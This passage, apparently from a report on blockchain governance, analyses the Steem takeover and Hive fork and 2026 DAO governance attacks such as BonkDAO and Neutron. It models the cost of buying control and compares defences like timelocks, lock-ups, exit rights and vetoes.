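Li, Xu and colleagues searched for accounts that had been inactive in elections for at least a year and then suddenly voted in a new way. They found nine on the day of the takeover, and eight of them acted together, including the three exchanges and three of the frozen Steemit accounts. Steem's users had known about these large holdings but had regarded the exchanges and Steemit as neutral, so a takeover had seemed possible only in theory.

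### How resistance formed and failed

Protests began at once, and the exchanges backed down within about a day. Binance's chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, said he had approved what he thought was a routine upgrade and would probably remove the vote. ForkLog reports that Sun announced an hour later that he had never intended to take over the network and that all parties would withdraw their votes. Binance and Huobi withdrew theirs, but Poloniex kept voting for about two and a half months, and the main founder account supported producers until August.

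Meanwhile, a large holder named Dan Hensley publicly asked users either to make him their proxy or to cast all 30 of their votes for the former producers. Li, Palanisamy and colleagues counted nearly 40,000 voting and proxy transactions within a day, a hundred times the usual number. By the fifth day, the users who followed his call had three times the voting power of those who had changed nothing.

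Four of the former producers were back in the top 20 on 3 March. Producers told CoinDesk for *Steem Community Mobilizes Popular Vote in Battle With Justin Sun* that this was enough to block further updates, since changes needed 17 approvals. Two of the four had votes from more than 10,000 accounts, while the leading producer on Sun's side had votes from 51. The number of accounts made no difference, because Steem votes are weighted by coins.

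By 8 March each side had ten seats. Every community candidate who overtook Sun's bloc replaced one of his producers, but the community needed 17 seats to freeze his stake again. Both sides bought more STEEM to gain votes. Hensley spent $400,000, and a Steemit manager told him that Sun was buying about $60,000 worth a day. On 16 March Sun received another 2.6 million STEEM from Binance and regained control. This was equal to only 4% of his founder stake, but it added 2.6 million votes to each of his candidates at once.

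### Would fewer votes per coin have helped?

Li, Palanisamy and colleagues model the contest as a game. An attacker needs 17 of the 20 elected seats, and the defenders need four to stop it. The defenders do best by concentrating on exactly four candidates, and the attacker by supporting exactly 17. If each coin carries v votes, the attacker needs

17 × min(v, 4) / (4 × min(v, 17))

coins for every coin on the defenders' side.

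| Votes per coin | Attacker's coins needed per defending coin |
|---|---|
| 30 (Steem's rule) | 1 |
| 17 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 4.25 |
| 1 | 4.25 |

With 30 votes, a coin can support all the candidates either side needs, so neither side has an advantage. With four votes, a defending coin can still support all four candidates its side needs, but an attacking coin can support only four of its 17. Reducing the number further restricts both sides equally, so the defenders gain no further advantage. *Centralized Decentralization* (Jeong, 2020) likewise finds that fewer votes per account make a takeover more expensive only up to a point, so the one-vote limit that some networks have adopted may be unnecessary.

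The model assumes that defenders coordinate, as they did after Hensley's call, but they usually don't before an attack. More than half of Steem's voters used fewer than three of their 30 votes, and many supported candidates with no chance of a seat. Li, Palanisamy and colleagues used real votes from 2018 to 2020 to simulate different voting rules. Steem was hardest to take over with one vote per coin, while EOS, a similar network whose voters had more varied preferences, was hardest to take over with 30. These results depend on a guess that voters allowed fewer votes would keep the candidates they had supported longest.

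In December 2021, EOS's producers stopped its founding company from transferring a founder stake of about 6% of the supply, and no takeover followed. Li, Palanisamy and colleagues attribute this to EOS's greater resistance to takeovers, but the stake was also much smaller than Sun's in Steem.

Neither voting rule would have given Steem's users time to respond on 2 March. Li, Xu and colleagues suggest a delay before new votes count. Even a one-day delay would have let the protests reach the exchanges before the producers changed.

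### Hive and the seizure of opponents' coins

The former producers and their supporters left Steem. The Block's *Steem community plans hard fork to expel Justin Sun’s Steemit* (2020) reported their plan to copy the blockchain under a new name, Hive. When Hive started on 20 March, most STEEM holders received one HIVE coin for each STEEM they held, but the founder stake and accounts that had voted for Sun's producers received none. Many of those accounts belonged to Korean users, some of whom found out they were excluded only by reading the code.

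A lawyer in the Hive community argued that excluding these users took nothing from them. He compared it to handing $100 bills to half the people in a bank, which he said is legal, unlike taking $100 from the other half. The excluded users kept their STEEM, but because of how they had voted, they lost their share of a network they had helped build.

Li, Xu and colleagues measured how concentrated power was by crediting each block to the voters who had elected its producer. Before the takeover, it took 49 voters to account for half the blocks. On 2 March, that number fell to two. It recovered to about 14 during the voting contest, and after the split it was five on Steem and 29 on Hive. Of the 27 producers who had dominated Steem, 25 continued on Hive.

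The producers who remained on Steem acted against those who had left. In early April they froze eight accounts holding STEEM worth $3.2 million. Their *Steem Consensus Witness Statement* on the freeze accused the former producers of abandoning a chain they had promised to protect. In May another update took about 23 million STEEM, worth $5 million, from 65 accounts. Sun denied any part in the decision, though his stake still supported the producers who made it.

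An unknown person then diverted the coins to Bittrex, an exchange, with a message asking it to return them to their owners. Bittrex held on to them, and Hensley and others sued. Judge Elizabeth Dillon's *Memorandum Opinion* describes a dispute over who owned the coins, to which Steemit was also a party. Bittrex had asked the court to settle the competing claims.

### What happened to the prices

The price of STEEM doubled to about $0.30 when Sun's purchase became public. It was about $0.20 when the producers froze his stake, and still about $0.20 on 16 March, two weeks after the takeover and four days after the whole cryptocurrency market crashed. At the time of the May seizure it was about $0.22. These approximate values, taken from reported transactions, show no sign of a large, lasting fall.

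The contest may have supported the price, since both sides were buying coins for their votes. When a takeover sets off a bidding war, d in the deterrence inequality can be close to zero or negative while it lasts. The plan for Hive gave people another reason to buy, because most STEEM holders would receive free HIVE.

Within weeks of the split, all HIVE coins together were worth $234 million, about three times as much as all STEEM. A fifth of that would be $47 million, so being left out of Hive probably cost Sun far more than any fall in STEEM's price did. Users could impose this penalty only because enough of them moved to Hive together.

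### Who was the attacker?

If the price of STEEM had fallen by 30%, the three exchanges' customers would have lost about $2.2 million on the coins the exchanges had locked. Buterin called the takeover a "de facto bribe attack", in which exchanges offer their customers convenience and get their votes in return. But there is little sign that Binance and Huobi wanted to harm Steem. The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020) reports that both denied taking bribes. A Huobi executive later said that Sun had warned of an attack on the network without mentioning that the frozen coins were his own. The exchanges had little reason to check Sun's warning, since none of their own money was at risk. They changed course because customers complained.

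Sun was the kind of large holder on whom the usual defence of proof of stake relies. He told Steem's users that he wanted to make money, not to have power. But the freeze had removed his reason for restraint. His coins were worth about $13 million at the market price and nothing to him if they stayed frozen. If a takeover lowered the price by d, he would recover

(1 − d) × $13 million,

which is still $1.3 million after a 90% fall. A large holder who expects to lose the whole stake anyway has no reason to protect its price.

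The former producers were the first to freeze coins, and they froze Sun's before he had voted with them. They had their own interests to protect. A commenter on Steemit's *Restoring Community Governance* estimated that a top-20 seat paid $1,660 a month. Opponents of the freeze asked why anyone would invest in a network whose producers could take away a holder's coins. One producer replied by asking why anyone would invest if Sun could elect those producers by himself.

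All these acts were valid under Steem's voting rules, and each side described the other as the aggressor. *An Open Letter to the Community*, from Sun's side, condemned the freeze but acknowledged that Steemit had not used its stake to vote for producers. Feichtinger and colleagues list the takeover among attacks, with Sun as the winner. If Steemit's promise still applied to the coins after the sale, the producers were enforcing a condition that every holder knew about, and Sun was the attacker. If the promise no longer applied, the producers had taken control of Sun's property, and he used his allies' votes to get it back.

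The promise has no bearing on two other acts: the exchanges used their customers' coins without asking, and in May the producers who remained on Steem took $5 million from people who had opposed them. The seizure most clearly violates the standard that a stakeholder should not use its votes to take other people's assets, and the producers who carried it out owed their seats to the network's largest holder.

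## How much does control cost, compared with what it controls?

Most of the coins in the fight over Steem belonged to people already connected with the network, but many people who attack DAOs have no such connection. They find a treasury that a vote can empty, buy just enough tokens to win, and then sell the tokens or write them off. The long-standing holders may all have good reasons to protect the token's price, but that doesn't stop a newcomer if those holders don't vote.

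Let C be the cost of control, the money needed to obtain enough votes to pass a proposal. A newcomer who buys those votes, and faces neither slashing nor a hedge, has a stake worth C. The attack doesn't pay when

B < dC.

Since d can't exceed 1, the newcomer can't lose more than C. If the private gain is larger than C, the attack is profitable whichever estimate of d is right, even if the token becomes worthless.

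Suppose a DAO has $10 billion of tokens, like the network in the running example, and holders of 1% of them vote against a proposal. If there is no quorum, a newcomer can outvote them with slightly more than $100 million of tokens. That gives the newcomer as much power over this vote as the 10% holder would have, but if the price fell by 30%, the newcomer would lose about $30 million and the 10% holder would lose $300 million.

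### What sets the price of a majority

Suppose a proposal needs more votes for than against, and the votes for it must also reach a quorum of Q tokens. If opponents cast N votes and each token costs P, an attacker without allies needs about

C = P × (the larger of Q and N).

The total number of tokens matters only if the DAO defines its quorum as a percentage of the supply. If votes against a proposal also count towards the quorum, a small opposition can help the attacker reach it. With a quorum of 100 tokens and 20 votes against, the attacker needs only 80 tokens.

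Turnout is usually low. Falk and colleagues found that voters in four large DAOs cast about 5% of all tokens, and the average across a wider group of 26 DAOs is about the same. To outvote everyone who normally takes part, an attacker would need about 5% of all tokens. That is still expensive when the token is valuable, and most votes in those four DAOs would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to sway. If the token's price falls by 99% and turnout stays the same, the cost of control also falls by 99%.

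A high quorum sets a minimum cost for control. The Cosmos Hub, a proof-of-stake network, requires 40% participation. Large validators who don't vote make that quorum harder to reach, according to *Cosmos Hub Validator Call*, a recap on the network's forum. A DAO whose members rarely vote can't adopt such a rule without blocking its own ordinary decisions, so many DAOs choose a low quorum, which is cheap for an attacker to meet.

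The formula gives only a rough figure. Large purchases push up the price, so buying 5% of a thinly traded token can cost far more than the quoted price suggests. But C is the money an attacker needs at the start, and the attacker may recover most of it by selling the tokens later.

### BonkDAO: a fifth of the treasury's value

The attack on BonkDAO in July 2026 shows how a quorum can set the price of control. According to Hypernative's *The Bonk DAO Governance Drain* (2026), a proposal needed approval from 1% of all BONK, and the DAO had no timelock. On 30 June, someone submitted a proposal called "Sowellian BonkDAO". The proposer promised reform in the text, but one of the two listed actions transferred 4.4 trillion BONK to a wallet the proposer controlled. Anyone who opened the proposal during the next six days could have seen the transfer.

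According to Rekt, another wallet gathered 882 billion BONK on 4 and 5 July by buying on exchanges and borrowing from a lending service. This was 1.003% of the supply, just over the quorum. Estimates of its value range from $4.1 million to $4.4 million. Opponents cast 711 million votes, with tokens worth about $3,300 at the price implied by Hypernative's figures.

Without the quorum, a few thousand dollars' worth of BONK would have won the vote. The quorum raised that cost more than a thousandfold, but the treasury held about 5% of all BONK, so the votes still cost only a fifth of what the attacker could steal. A higher BONK price would not have changed that ratio, because the attacker was buying and stealing the same token. At ten times the price, the votes would have cost about $41 million and the theft would have brought in $205 million.

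With a quorum above 5%, buying enough votes would have cost more than the treasury was worth, but the attacker could still have resold the tokens. It withdrew its staked tokens after the vote, so its real expenses were the loss from BONK's fall in price, plus trading costs and interest.

BonkDAO said it was working with exchanges and the Solana Foundation and had notified law enforcement, according to a statement quoted in The Defiant's *BonkDAO treasury drained of 20m via malicious proposal*. It later told holders that no individual wallets had lost funds, according to QuillAudits, a security company. The thief moved about $19 million of the BONK to a wallet controlled by three keys. Nobody had frozen any of it when Rekt wrote its account.

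### Was it a takeover or a theft?

Some commentators argued that the attacker had stolen nothing, because it had followed every rule in the code. In *Exploit or Just Lax Governance?*, Castro (2026) quotes Phil Fogel, co-founder of the cryptocurrency firm Cork Protocol, who called the attack a "hostile takeover of an entity trading below its liquidation value".

The comparison with a company takeover doesn't quite fit. All BONK together was worth roughly $440 million, more than twenty times the treasury, so buying the whole supply would have lost money. But the votes needed to take the treasury were cheap. The buyer of a majority of a company also gets no right to the minority's share of the assets, so the other shareholders receive their part of any cash it pays out. The buyer at BonkDAO took nearly the whole treasury with about 1% of the tokens.

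Patrick Quinn, a lawyer who specialises in blockchain cases, told Castro that company law would almost certainly invalidate a transaction in which a shareholder voted to give itself company funds. A controlling shareholder might also be liable for self-dealing. Token holders could sue for fraud, theft or unjust enrichment, and a court might order the attacker to return the BONK. But it would be harder to prove that the attacker breached a duty to the other holders, because it isn't clear that a token buyer owes them one.

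Gabriel Shapiro, another lawyer in the field, thought the attacker's position was more defensible than much of the power insiders exercise in DAOs. The attacker had bought its votes on the open market, while insiders often receive theirs when a project first distributes its tokens. That is a fair complaint about insiders, but buying votes doesn't give the buyer any better claim to the other holders' money.

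As with the 2023 relay exploit, the token's price did not penalize the attacker, but the law could. A court that can identify the attacker can take away the whole $20 million, regardless of BONK's price.

### Neutron: $20,199 of votes over $9 million

BonkDAO's attacker stole from holders of the token it had bought, but the attack on Neutron on 22 September 2026 hit people who didn't need to own any of Neutron's token. Other teams had built applications on the chain, including Astroport, an exchange, and Drop, a liquid staking service. Their users had deposited assets such as ATOM, the Cosmos Hub's coin. Development had already stopped, and Neutron's own token, NTRN, had lost almost all its value, but the deposits were still there.

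Antipov (2026) reports in *Купить власть за $20000 и украсть миллионы. Крипторынок накрыла серия атак* that the attacker prepared by submitting a proposal called "AIATO: AI Agent Takeover", which looked like an experiment with AI in blockchain governance. It contained 11 commands to replace the administrators of contracts belonging to the applications Astroport and Drop. Changes to these contracts needed signatures from several people, but Neutron's token holders could vote to replace those signatories.

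About an hour before voting closed, the attacker uploaded a program that could withdraw everything from a contract. It then bought 31.62 million NTRN for $20,199. Whale Alert's *Cosmos Hub resumes after 24-hour outage following attacker stake* (2026) reports that the attacker staked the tokens 12 minutes before the expedited vote closed. After the proposal passed, the attacker switched ten contracts to the new program and began to empty them. The active part of the attack took about 24 minutes.

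GoPlus Security, a company that analyses such thefts, estimated that all staked NTRN was worth about $113,000. The attacker therefore bought less than a fifth of the stake. This was enough to decide the vote only because too few of the other holders voted against the attacker.

The attacker took about $1.8 million, 89 times the $20,199 it would have lost if the price of NTRN had completely collapsed. Even someone who owned every staked token would have had only $113,000 to lose. In the earlier examples, larger holders are deterred more because they bear more of the damage. On Neutron, depositors bore most of the damage, so no share of the tokens was large enough to deter this attack, and the largest honest holder had almost as much reason to carry it out as a newcomer did.

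The depositors might have protected more than $9 million by staking another $20,000 or so of NTRN in time to vote no. But they had 12 minutes after the attacker's stake appeared, and many probably didn't know that NTRN holders could take their deposits. Each depositor would also have had to pay for votes that protected everyone else, whereas an attacker keeps the whole gain.

If Neutron had fixed voting weights when the vote opened, the attacker would have had to show its stake earlier. The purchase would have been just as affordable, but opponents would have had the whole voting period to notice it.

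### The Cosmos Hub stops its own chain

Neutron paused soon after the attack, but by then some of the stolen funds had reached Ethereum, and the attacker held a large amount of ATOM on the Cosmos Hub. The Hub's validators stopped their chain to keep the ATOM there. The outage lasted 24 hours and 48 minutes, according to Whale Alert, and ended at noon UTC on 23 September.

*Cosmos Hub Validator Call* reports that before the attack, three entities together had enough voting power to halt the Hub. The forum recap treats this as a weakness and sets a target of at least seven entities. Here the power to halt a chain, usually a threat to users, helped the victims, but the same concentration would let three operators stop the chain for a worse reason. The halt also left all the Hub's users unable to use their coins for a day because of a vote on another network, even though nobody had exploited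 the Hub itself.

The validators also moved the attacker's ATOM to a wallet controlled jointly by several validator companies, so they could return it. The attacker had no reason to sign such a transfer, so the validators must have agreed to make an exception to the usual signature rule when they restarted the software. They were taking back stolen property, but they could have done the same to an honest owner. On Steem, block producers used similar power against opponents who had stolen nothing.

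Accounts differ on how much ATOM the validators moved. Antipov gives 1,227,121, and Whale Alert gives 1.23 million. White, whose sources include the Hub's forum statement on the recovery, gives about 1.73 million.

The dollar amounts in Toon (2026), *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack*, fit the lower figure of 1.23 million ATOM better than 1.73 million. Toon lists about $5 million on Neutron, $2.2 million in ATOM on the Hub, $1.8 million on Ethereum and a little over $300,000 in an unfinished exchange. The total is $9.3 million, which equals the combined assets of the two applications. If the Hub wallet had held 1.73 million ATOM, worth about $3.2 million, the total would be at least $10 million. The unfinished exchange was due to go back to the Hub, but it would have added only about 160,000 ATOM, a third of the gap between the two figures. So 1.23 million seems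 the better figure for what was in the wallet when the chain stopped, though the validators may have recovered more by other routes.

By either figure, the attacker kept only about a fifth of what it took from the contracts. Even if the validators had recovered 99% of the assets, the remaining $93,000 would have been more than four times the price of the votes.

### When the votes belong to one group and the assets to another

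The table compares attacks for which both the cost of control and the value controlled are known. It includes the first of the two attacks on Indexed Finance. Blockworks reports that the attacker needed $4,000 of tokens to reach a quorum for control of a treasury of about $92,000.

| Target | Cost of control | Value controlled | Value per dollar of cost | Amount taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
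| BonkDAO, July 2026 | $4.1–4.4 million | About $20 million | About $5 | About $20 million | Most of the BONK moved to a new wallet; DAO sought help from exchanges and police |
| Indexed Finance, November 2023 | $4,000 | $92,000 | $23 | Nothing | Holders voted the proposal down |
| Neutron, September 2026 | $20,199 | About $9.4 million | About $465 | About $1.8 million got out | Validators halted two chains and recovered ATOM |
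| BarnBridge, July 2026 | About $600 | At least $777,000 | About $1,300 | $777,000 | Attacker emptied about 50 users' wallets |

BarnBridge, a service for earning interest, has the highest ratio in the table, and the money came from users' wallets rather than its treasury. Years earlier, users had given BarnBridge's contracts permission to withdraw USDC, a stablecoin, and many never cancelled it. Blockaid's *Governance Takeovers* explains that the attacker locked about 32,000 BOND, BarnBridge's governance token, and passed what looked like a routine software upgrade. The upgrade gave the attacker control of a contract that could use the old permissions. That contract then withdrew the users' USDC in two rounds, eight minutes apart.

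A fall in BOND's price could not protect those users. Buyers valued BOND by what they expected to gain from owning it, and an old permission to withdraw a stranger's USDC added nothing to that unless the owner intended to steal. The same is true of the deposits on Neutron. A token can therefore become nearly worthless while its votes still control millions of dollars.

Token of Power, a small project on Ethereum, had only 16,384 tokens in June 2026, and an attacker acquired just over half of them. In a single transaction, the attacker used its votes to propose, approve and carry out the creation of 10 billion more, then sold the new tokens into a trading pool for ether worth $1.59 million. The money came from whoever had put ether into that pool. Dilution wiped out nearly all the value of the original tokens, but the attacker no longer needed them.

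BonkDAO is the exception among these cases, since BONK was a large, actively traded token and the treasury belonged to its holders. According to Rekt, about 18,000 members could have voted on the proposal, but only seven wallets did. The holders who didn't vote together had more than enough BONK to defeat it, but most of them owned too little to make checking every proposal worth their time.

### How common is cheap control?

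Blockaid counted at least seven takeovers on three blockchains between 9 June and 6 August 2026, with combined losses of about $22 million. BonkDAO accounts for roughly 90% of those losses, so the total is a poor guide to a typical case. The other takeovers include Panther, where the winning vote gave control over protocol upgrades, and Unicly, where the attacker borrowed the votes for a single block. Blockaid sells software that blocks malicious transactions and Hypernative sells monitoring, so both companies have a reason to emphasise the danger, but the thefts are recorded on public ledgers.

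The table includes only DAOs that someone chose to attack, so it isn't representative of DAOs in general. Attackers look for targets where votes are cheap and assets are large, which means the ratios in the table are probably much higher than average. Of the DAOs that nobody has attacked, some may be too expensive to take over, some may have nothing worth stealing, and others may be as exposed as Neutron was without anyone having noticed.

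Rekt says that more than 800 DAOs use the same voting platform as BonkDAO with the same 1% quorum. If each had a treasury worth five times its quorum and no other safeguards, we would expect far more thefts than have been recorded. But the successful attacks alone can't show how likely a DAO with cheap votes is to lose its money. That would require data on all 800, including how much each treasury holds, who normally votes and whether anyone can block a transfer.

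## Which takeovers failed, and what stopped them?

Failed takeovers can show which defences work, but they are harder to find than thefts because nobody has a loss to report. Feichtinger and colleagues compiled their list of 28 incidents by searching papers, audits, news articles, blog posts and tweets, and asking experts. The list probably misses attempts that failed quietly. It also includes a few events that weren't attacks, such as a bug on the voting website Tally that turned votes against proposals into votes in favour.

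| Method | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Buying, borrowing or otherwise controlling tokens | 14 |
| Exploiting human error or deceiving voters | 9 |
| Exploiting flaws in code | 9 |
| Bribery | 4 |

The numbers add up to more than 28 because eight incidents combined several methods. Security auditors would have missed most of these attacks because they look almost exclusively for flaws in code.

Pahari and colleagues re-examined the list in 2026 and counted 16 incidents that different voting rules would have prevented. Six of them exploited a bug in the voting software. In the other ten, the attacker acquired tokens, and five of those attempts failed. In all five, a trusted party could cancel the proposal or refuse to carry it out.

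The trusted party wasn't always the one who stopped the attacker. At Indexed Finance, for example, ordinary voters narrowly defeated the first attacker. Ten cases are also too few to measure how much a veto helps, especially as nobody knows how many attackers avoided a DAO because it had a veto.

### Somebody has to notice

Venus, a lending service, nearly lost control of its treasury in September 2021. A proposal would have given a group called Team Bravo control of Venus's voting and finances, and its author promised supporters $29 million in governance tokens. A majority voted in favour, but Venus's developers cancelled the proposal.

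The developers of Yuan Finance also had a veto that month but didn't use it in time. An attacker bought 4% of the tokens, won a vote and gained the power to create more. The attacker exchanged the new tokens for about $280,000 of ether and a stablecoin in public trading pools. The developers blocked later attempts to take the treasury.

Nobody was watching Synthetify's DAO, which had been inactive since December 2022. An attacker bought more tokens than the three biggest holders, then submitted more than 20 meaningless proposals over two months to check whether anyone else would vote, and nobody did. In October 2023 the attacker hid a transfer of the DAO's funds in another proposal, which passed unopposed after a seven-day vote. The DAO lost about $230,000.

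Voters at Tornado Cash, a service that hides where payments come from, did take part but approved a malicious proposal. In May 2023 an attacker submitted a near-copy of a proposal that voters had already accepted, with an extra function that let the attacker delete the new proposal's code. After winning the vote, the attacker deleted that code, replaced it with different code and withdrew governance tokens belonging to the DAO.

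A DAO's members also have to keep watching for attacks after they defeat one. In February 2022, members of Build Finance spotted a proposal that would have let an attacker create new tokens, and they voted it down. The next day the attacker moved its tokens to another wallet and tried again. This time nobody raised the alarm, and the attacker made about $470,000.

### Compound, July 2024

The buyers who won the vote at Compound could act openly. Their leader, known as Humpy, argued with opponents on the public forum and denied trying to steal anything. The proposal would have moved 499,000 COMP, worth $24 million, into goldCOMP, an investment vault run by Humpy's group, the Golden Boys. According to *Anatomy and antidote for Compound War*, the vault was supposed to earn 10% a year, but critics objected to the group controlling the money.

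Before the vote, an analyst had traced 325,000 tokens that were probably the group's, 75,000 short of the 400,000 needed for a quorum. Pahari and colleagues later linked 29 addresses to the group. Over four months, these had received 563,790 COMP from exchanges and borrowed another 118,089 from Compound's lending service. The proposal received 682,191 votes in favour, so if the group voted with all 681,879 of these tokens, only 312 votes came from anyone else.

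The proposal passed on 28 July with 51.84% of the votes, as Haig reports in *Compound Community Accuses Notorious Whale Of Engineering Governance Attack*. About 634,000 votes were against it. Opponents had cast fewer votes at each of the group's three attempts, and the rush of votes in the last 34 minutes left them almost no time to find more.

The group's own tokens, excluding borrowed ones, were worth about $27 million, more than the $24 million at stake. At BonkDAO, by contrast, the votes cost a fifth of what they controlled. Taking the whole $24 million would still have been profitable unless COMP's price had fallen by almost 90%.

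Nobody had the power to cancel the proposal against the group's will, so Compound's other members had to bargain. Rekt's *The Humpy Dance* reports that Bryan Colligan of Alpha Growth offered Humpy a COMP staking product in exchange for cancelling the proposal, and Bankless' *Compound Negotiates End to Governance Crisis* describes the same deal. Humpy accepted, and Compound's token holders later gave a group of signatories the power to cancel proposals.

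### Attempts in 2026

YAM Finance, a small DAO, has faced at least two takeover attempts. In July 2022 an attacker used a disguised proposal to try to take over its treasury of more than $3 million. The team noticed two days later and cancelled the proposal, as The Block's *Yam Finance thwarts governance attack aimed at hijacking its treasury* (2022) reports.

The other attempt became public on 2 September 2026. According to Whale Alert's *YAM Finance faces governance takeover attempt* (2026), someone had gathered about 504,000 YAM, enough to reach the quorum alone, and proposed to become administrator of the DAO's timelock. About $337,000 was at risk. Voting was still open when Whale Alert published its report.

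In August, the exchange Binance warned a DAO about a proposal that threatened its $1.2 million treasury and could take effect in less than 48 hours. Crowdfund Insider's *Binance Security Team Intervenes to Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat* reports that Binance urged the team to gather votes and asked other exchanges to suspend deposits of the token. The holders voted the proposal down. Even if they had lost, suspending deposits would have reduced the thief's private gain, B, by making the tokens harder to sell.

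Hypernative describes a similar rescue at Reserve, where holders took less than 24 hours to vote down a proposal aimed at the hyUSD token. Both accounts come from companies describing their own success. Binance did not name the DAO, so outsiders can't check how close that attack came to succeeding.

Moonwell, a lending service, had a much smaller margin for error. In 11 minutes, an attacker bought 40 million governance tokens for $1,808, proposed to take control, and cast enough votes to reach quorum. More than $1 million of users' money was at risk. DL News' *How an attacker spent just $1,808* reports that 68% of votes were against the proposal the day before voting closed. The security company Blockful still urged Moonwell's signatories to use their emergency powers, because the attacker might have had more tokens in other wallets and could have used them to vote in the final block.

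Late votes did succeed at Hifi Finance, another lending service, that October. The winner gained control of the DAO, created 25 million governance tokens and moved about $1 million of users' collateral, according to a blockchain researcher quoted in EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* (2026). When Feichtinger and colleagues examined Hifi in March 2024, it had a two-day timelock but no guardian (a person or group with special powers, such as cancelling proposals).

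### Keeping the attacker's money at risk

DAO votes have no slashing, so the deterrence inequality is again B < d(S − H). Snapshots and lock-ups are meant to ensure that the attacker still holds some stake, S, when the price falls.

Taking a snapshot of token balances before voting begins stops flash-loan attacks like the one at Beanstalk, but the choice of block matters. An audit of Snapshot X, a voting system, found that it used balances from the block just before a proposal appeared. Only the proposer knew when that would be, so they could borrow tokens for that block while everyone else was unprepared. The developers moved the snapshot to the block before voting starts.

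A snapshot keeps the attacker's money at risk only briefly, since the attacker can sell right after it. It also excludes defenders who buy or delegate tokens after it is taken. A longer delay before the snapshot gives defenders more time to prepare, but also lets the attacker buy more.

Lock-ups last longer. Curve holders must lock their tokens to vote. They can do so for up to four years, and a longer lock gives them more votes. A four-year lock would have made the Compound takeover much riskier, because the group could not have sold its $27 million of COMP after taking $24 million from the treasury. It would have deterred the BonkDAO attacker less, because the attacker stood to make a large profit even if its own tokens became worthless. A lock-up also can't stop a voter from betting against the token elsewhere.

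This protection requires honest holders to give up the right to sell their tokens for years. Some will decide not to vote, which can make control cheaper to buy. Those who do lock their tokens may look for other ways to earn money from them, as Curve's voters do when they accept payments from projects that want rewards.

### Giving opponents time to respond

An attacker who votes at the last minute can win with fewer tokens, because opponents don't know how many votes they have to beat. Angle, Origin and Frax, three stablecoin issuers, therefore extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches its quorum late. OpenZeppelin, which publishes widely used code for DAOs, offers a ready-made version of this rule.

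The rule would have helped at Compound. Until the final 34 minutes, the proposal had fewer than 119,000 votes in favour, less than a third of the quorum. But an attacker who knows the rule can reach the quorum early and hold back the rest of their votes.

Lido prevents this by accepting only votes against a proposal on the last day. Opponents can then respond to a late surge of support without facing another. But a large holder can still wait until the end to defeat a proposal, when the proposal's supporters can no longer respond.

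Illuvium, a gaming DAO, encrypts votes until voting ends. This keeps a proposal's opponents from skipping the vote because they see they are ahead, as some at Compound may have done. Illuvium holds its votes on a separate website because encrypted voting is expensive to run on Ethereum.

Timelocks give people time to respond after the vote. If depositors withdraw their assets during the delay, the attacker has less to steal, so B falls. If someone can cancel the proposal, the delay also gives them time to find out what it does. Aave has cancelled nine proposals that had already passed.

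A delay before a proposal takes effect is useless if nobody can act during it. On 23 August 2026 an attacker took about $8.5 million from six vaults at Term Finance, a lending service, after winning a vote in which almost nobody else took part. According to BlockSec (2026), the proposal was subject to a delay, but the system had no guardian and no way to cancel the proposal.

Delays also slow legitimate decisions. A lending service may need to change its collateral rules within hours when prices fall, and a two-day timelock prevents this unless someone has emergency powers. Attackers can then target those powers, as they did at Beanstalk.

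### Reducing what a winner can take

A DAO can also lower B directly by limiting how much one proposal can spend. The limit has to be small compared with the attacker's likely loss. At BonkDAO, the 7% fall in price would have cost the attacker about $300,000 on its own tokens, so even a limit of $1 million would have left a profit. The attacker could also have submitted several proposals. Strict limits also burden other members, because the DAO then needs several votes to approve one large payment.

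Exit rights are more powerful, at least in theory. They let holders who disagree with a decision take their share of the treasury before it takes effect. If the treasury is worth T and the attacker owns a fraction a of the tokens, then once everyone else has left, it can take only

B = aT.

The BonkDAO attacker had about 1% of the tokens, so it would have been left with about $200,000 of the $20 million treasury if every other holder had taken their share and left in time. But only seven wallets voted at BonkDAO, which suggests that many holders would not have acted in time.

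NounsDAO, which sells digital artworks that carry votes, used a rule of this kind in 2023. A large group of holders moved to a new DAO with their proportional share of the treasury, about $27 million, and could then withdraw their individual shares. Holders of DigixDAO voted to dissolve the organisation because the ether in its treasury was worth more than all its tokens.

Exit rights can attract people who only want the treasury. In 2022, YAM tokens traded at $0.11 while a proposed redemption would have paid $0.25 for each, so a buyer could have more than doubled their money without caring what happened to the project. Exit rights work best for money, which a DAO can divide among holders, and less well for powers it can't divide, such as setting a lending service's rules.

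Users who own no governance tokens need a different kind of protection. In 2025, Lido introduced dual governance for people who stake ether through it and hold its token, stETH. They can't vote in Lido's DAO, but they can lock their stETH to protest a decision. Locking 1% of all stETH delays the decision, and locking 10% stops the DAO from carrying out any decisions until the protesters have had a chance to withdraw their ether.

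Under Lido's dual governance, an attacker who buys enough of the governance token still has to wait while stakers withdraw their ether. Depositors on Neutron had no such protection when NTRN holders voted on their assets. The disadvantage of dual governance is that anyone with enough stETH can also delay useful decisions.

After a takeover succeeds, users can copy the whole system and leave out the attacker's tokens, as Steem's users did when they created Hive. If enough people move to the copy, this works like slashing, since the attacker loses its stake in the version they use. A DAO's members can copy its software just as easily, but the old DAO keeps control of the treasury unless its rules already allow a split.

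### How reliable does a veto have to be?

A veto reduces the chance that an attacker who wins a vote gets any money. Let v be the probability that someone cancels a malicious proposal in time. The attacker's average gain is then (1 − v)B. Suppose the attacker loses the full cost of its tokens, C, whether or not the proposal takes effect. The attack doesn't pay when

(1 − v)B < C.

The table shows how reliable the veto would have to be under this assumption. For Compound, it counts only the tokens the group owned.

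| Target | Cost or value of the attacker's tokens | Value at risk | Share of attacks a veto must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonwell | $1,808 | $1 million | 99.8% |
| Neutron | $20,199 | $9.4 million | 99.8% |
| BonkDAO | $4.4 million | $20 million | 78% |
| Compound, 2024 | $27 million | $24 million | None |

In reality, attackers can usually resell their tokens, so a veto has to be more reliable than this. If every attempt on BonkDAO cost the attacker 7% of the value of the tokens it held, attempts would be unprofitable only if a veto stopped more than 98% of them. Where votes are very cheap, a veto can prevent thefts but will discourage few attackers from trying.

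Its reliability depends on a few people paying attention. At Yuan Finance, they reacted too late. At Compound, the signatories' power to cancel proposals expired on 17 February 2025, and nobody submitted a proposal to renew it until 26 March, according to Compound's *Renew Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2025). Compound was therefore without its new protection for at least 37 days. The power lapsed again on 11 September, three days before a second renewal proposal, which extended it to September 2026.

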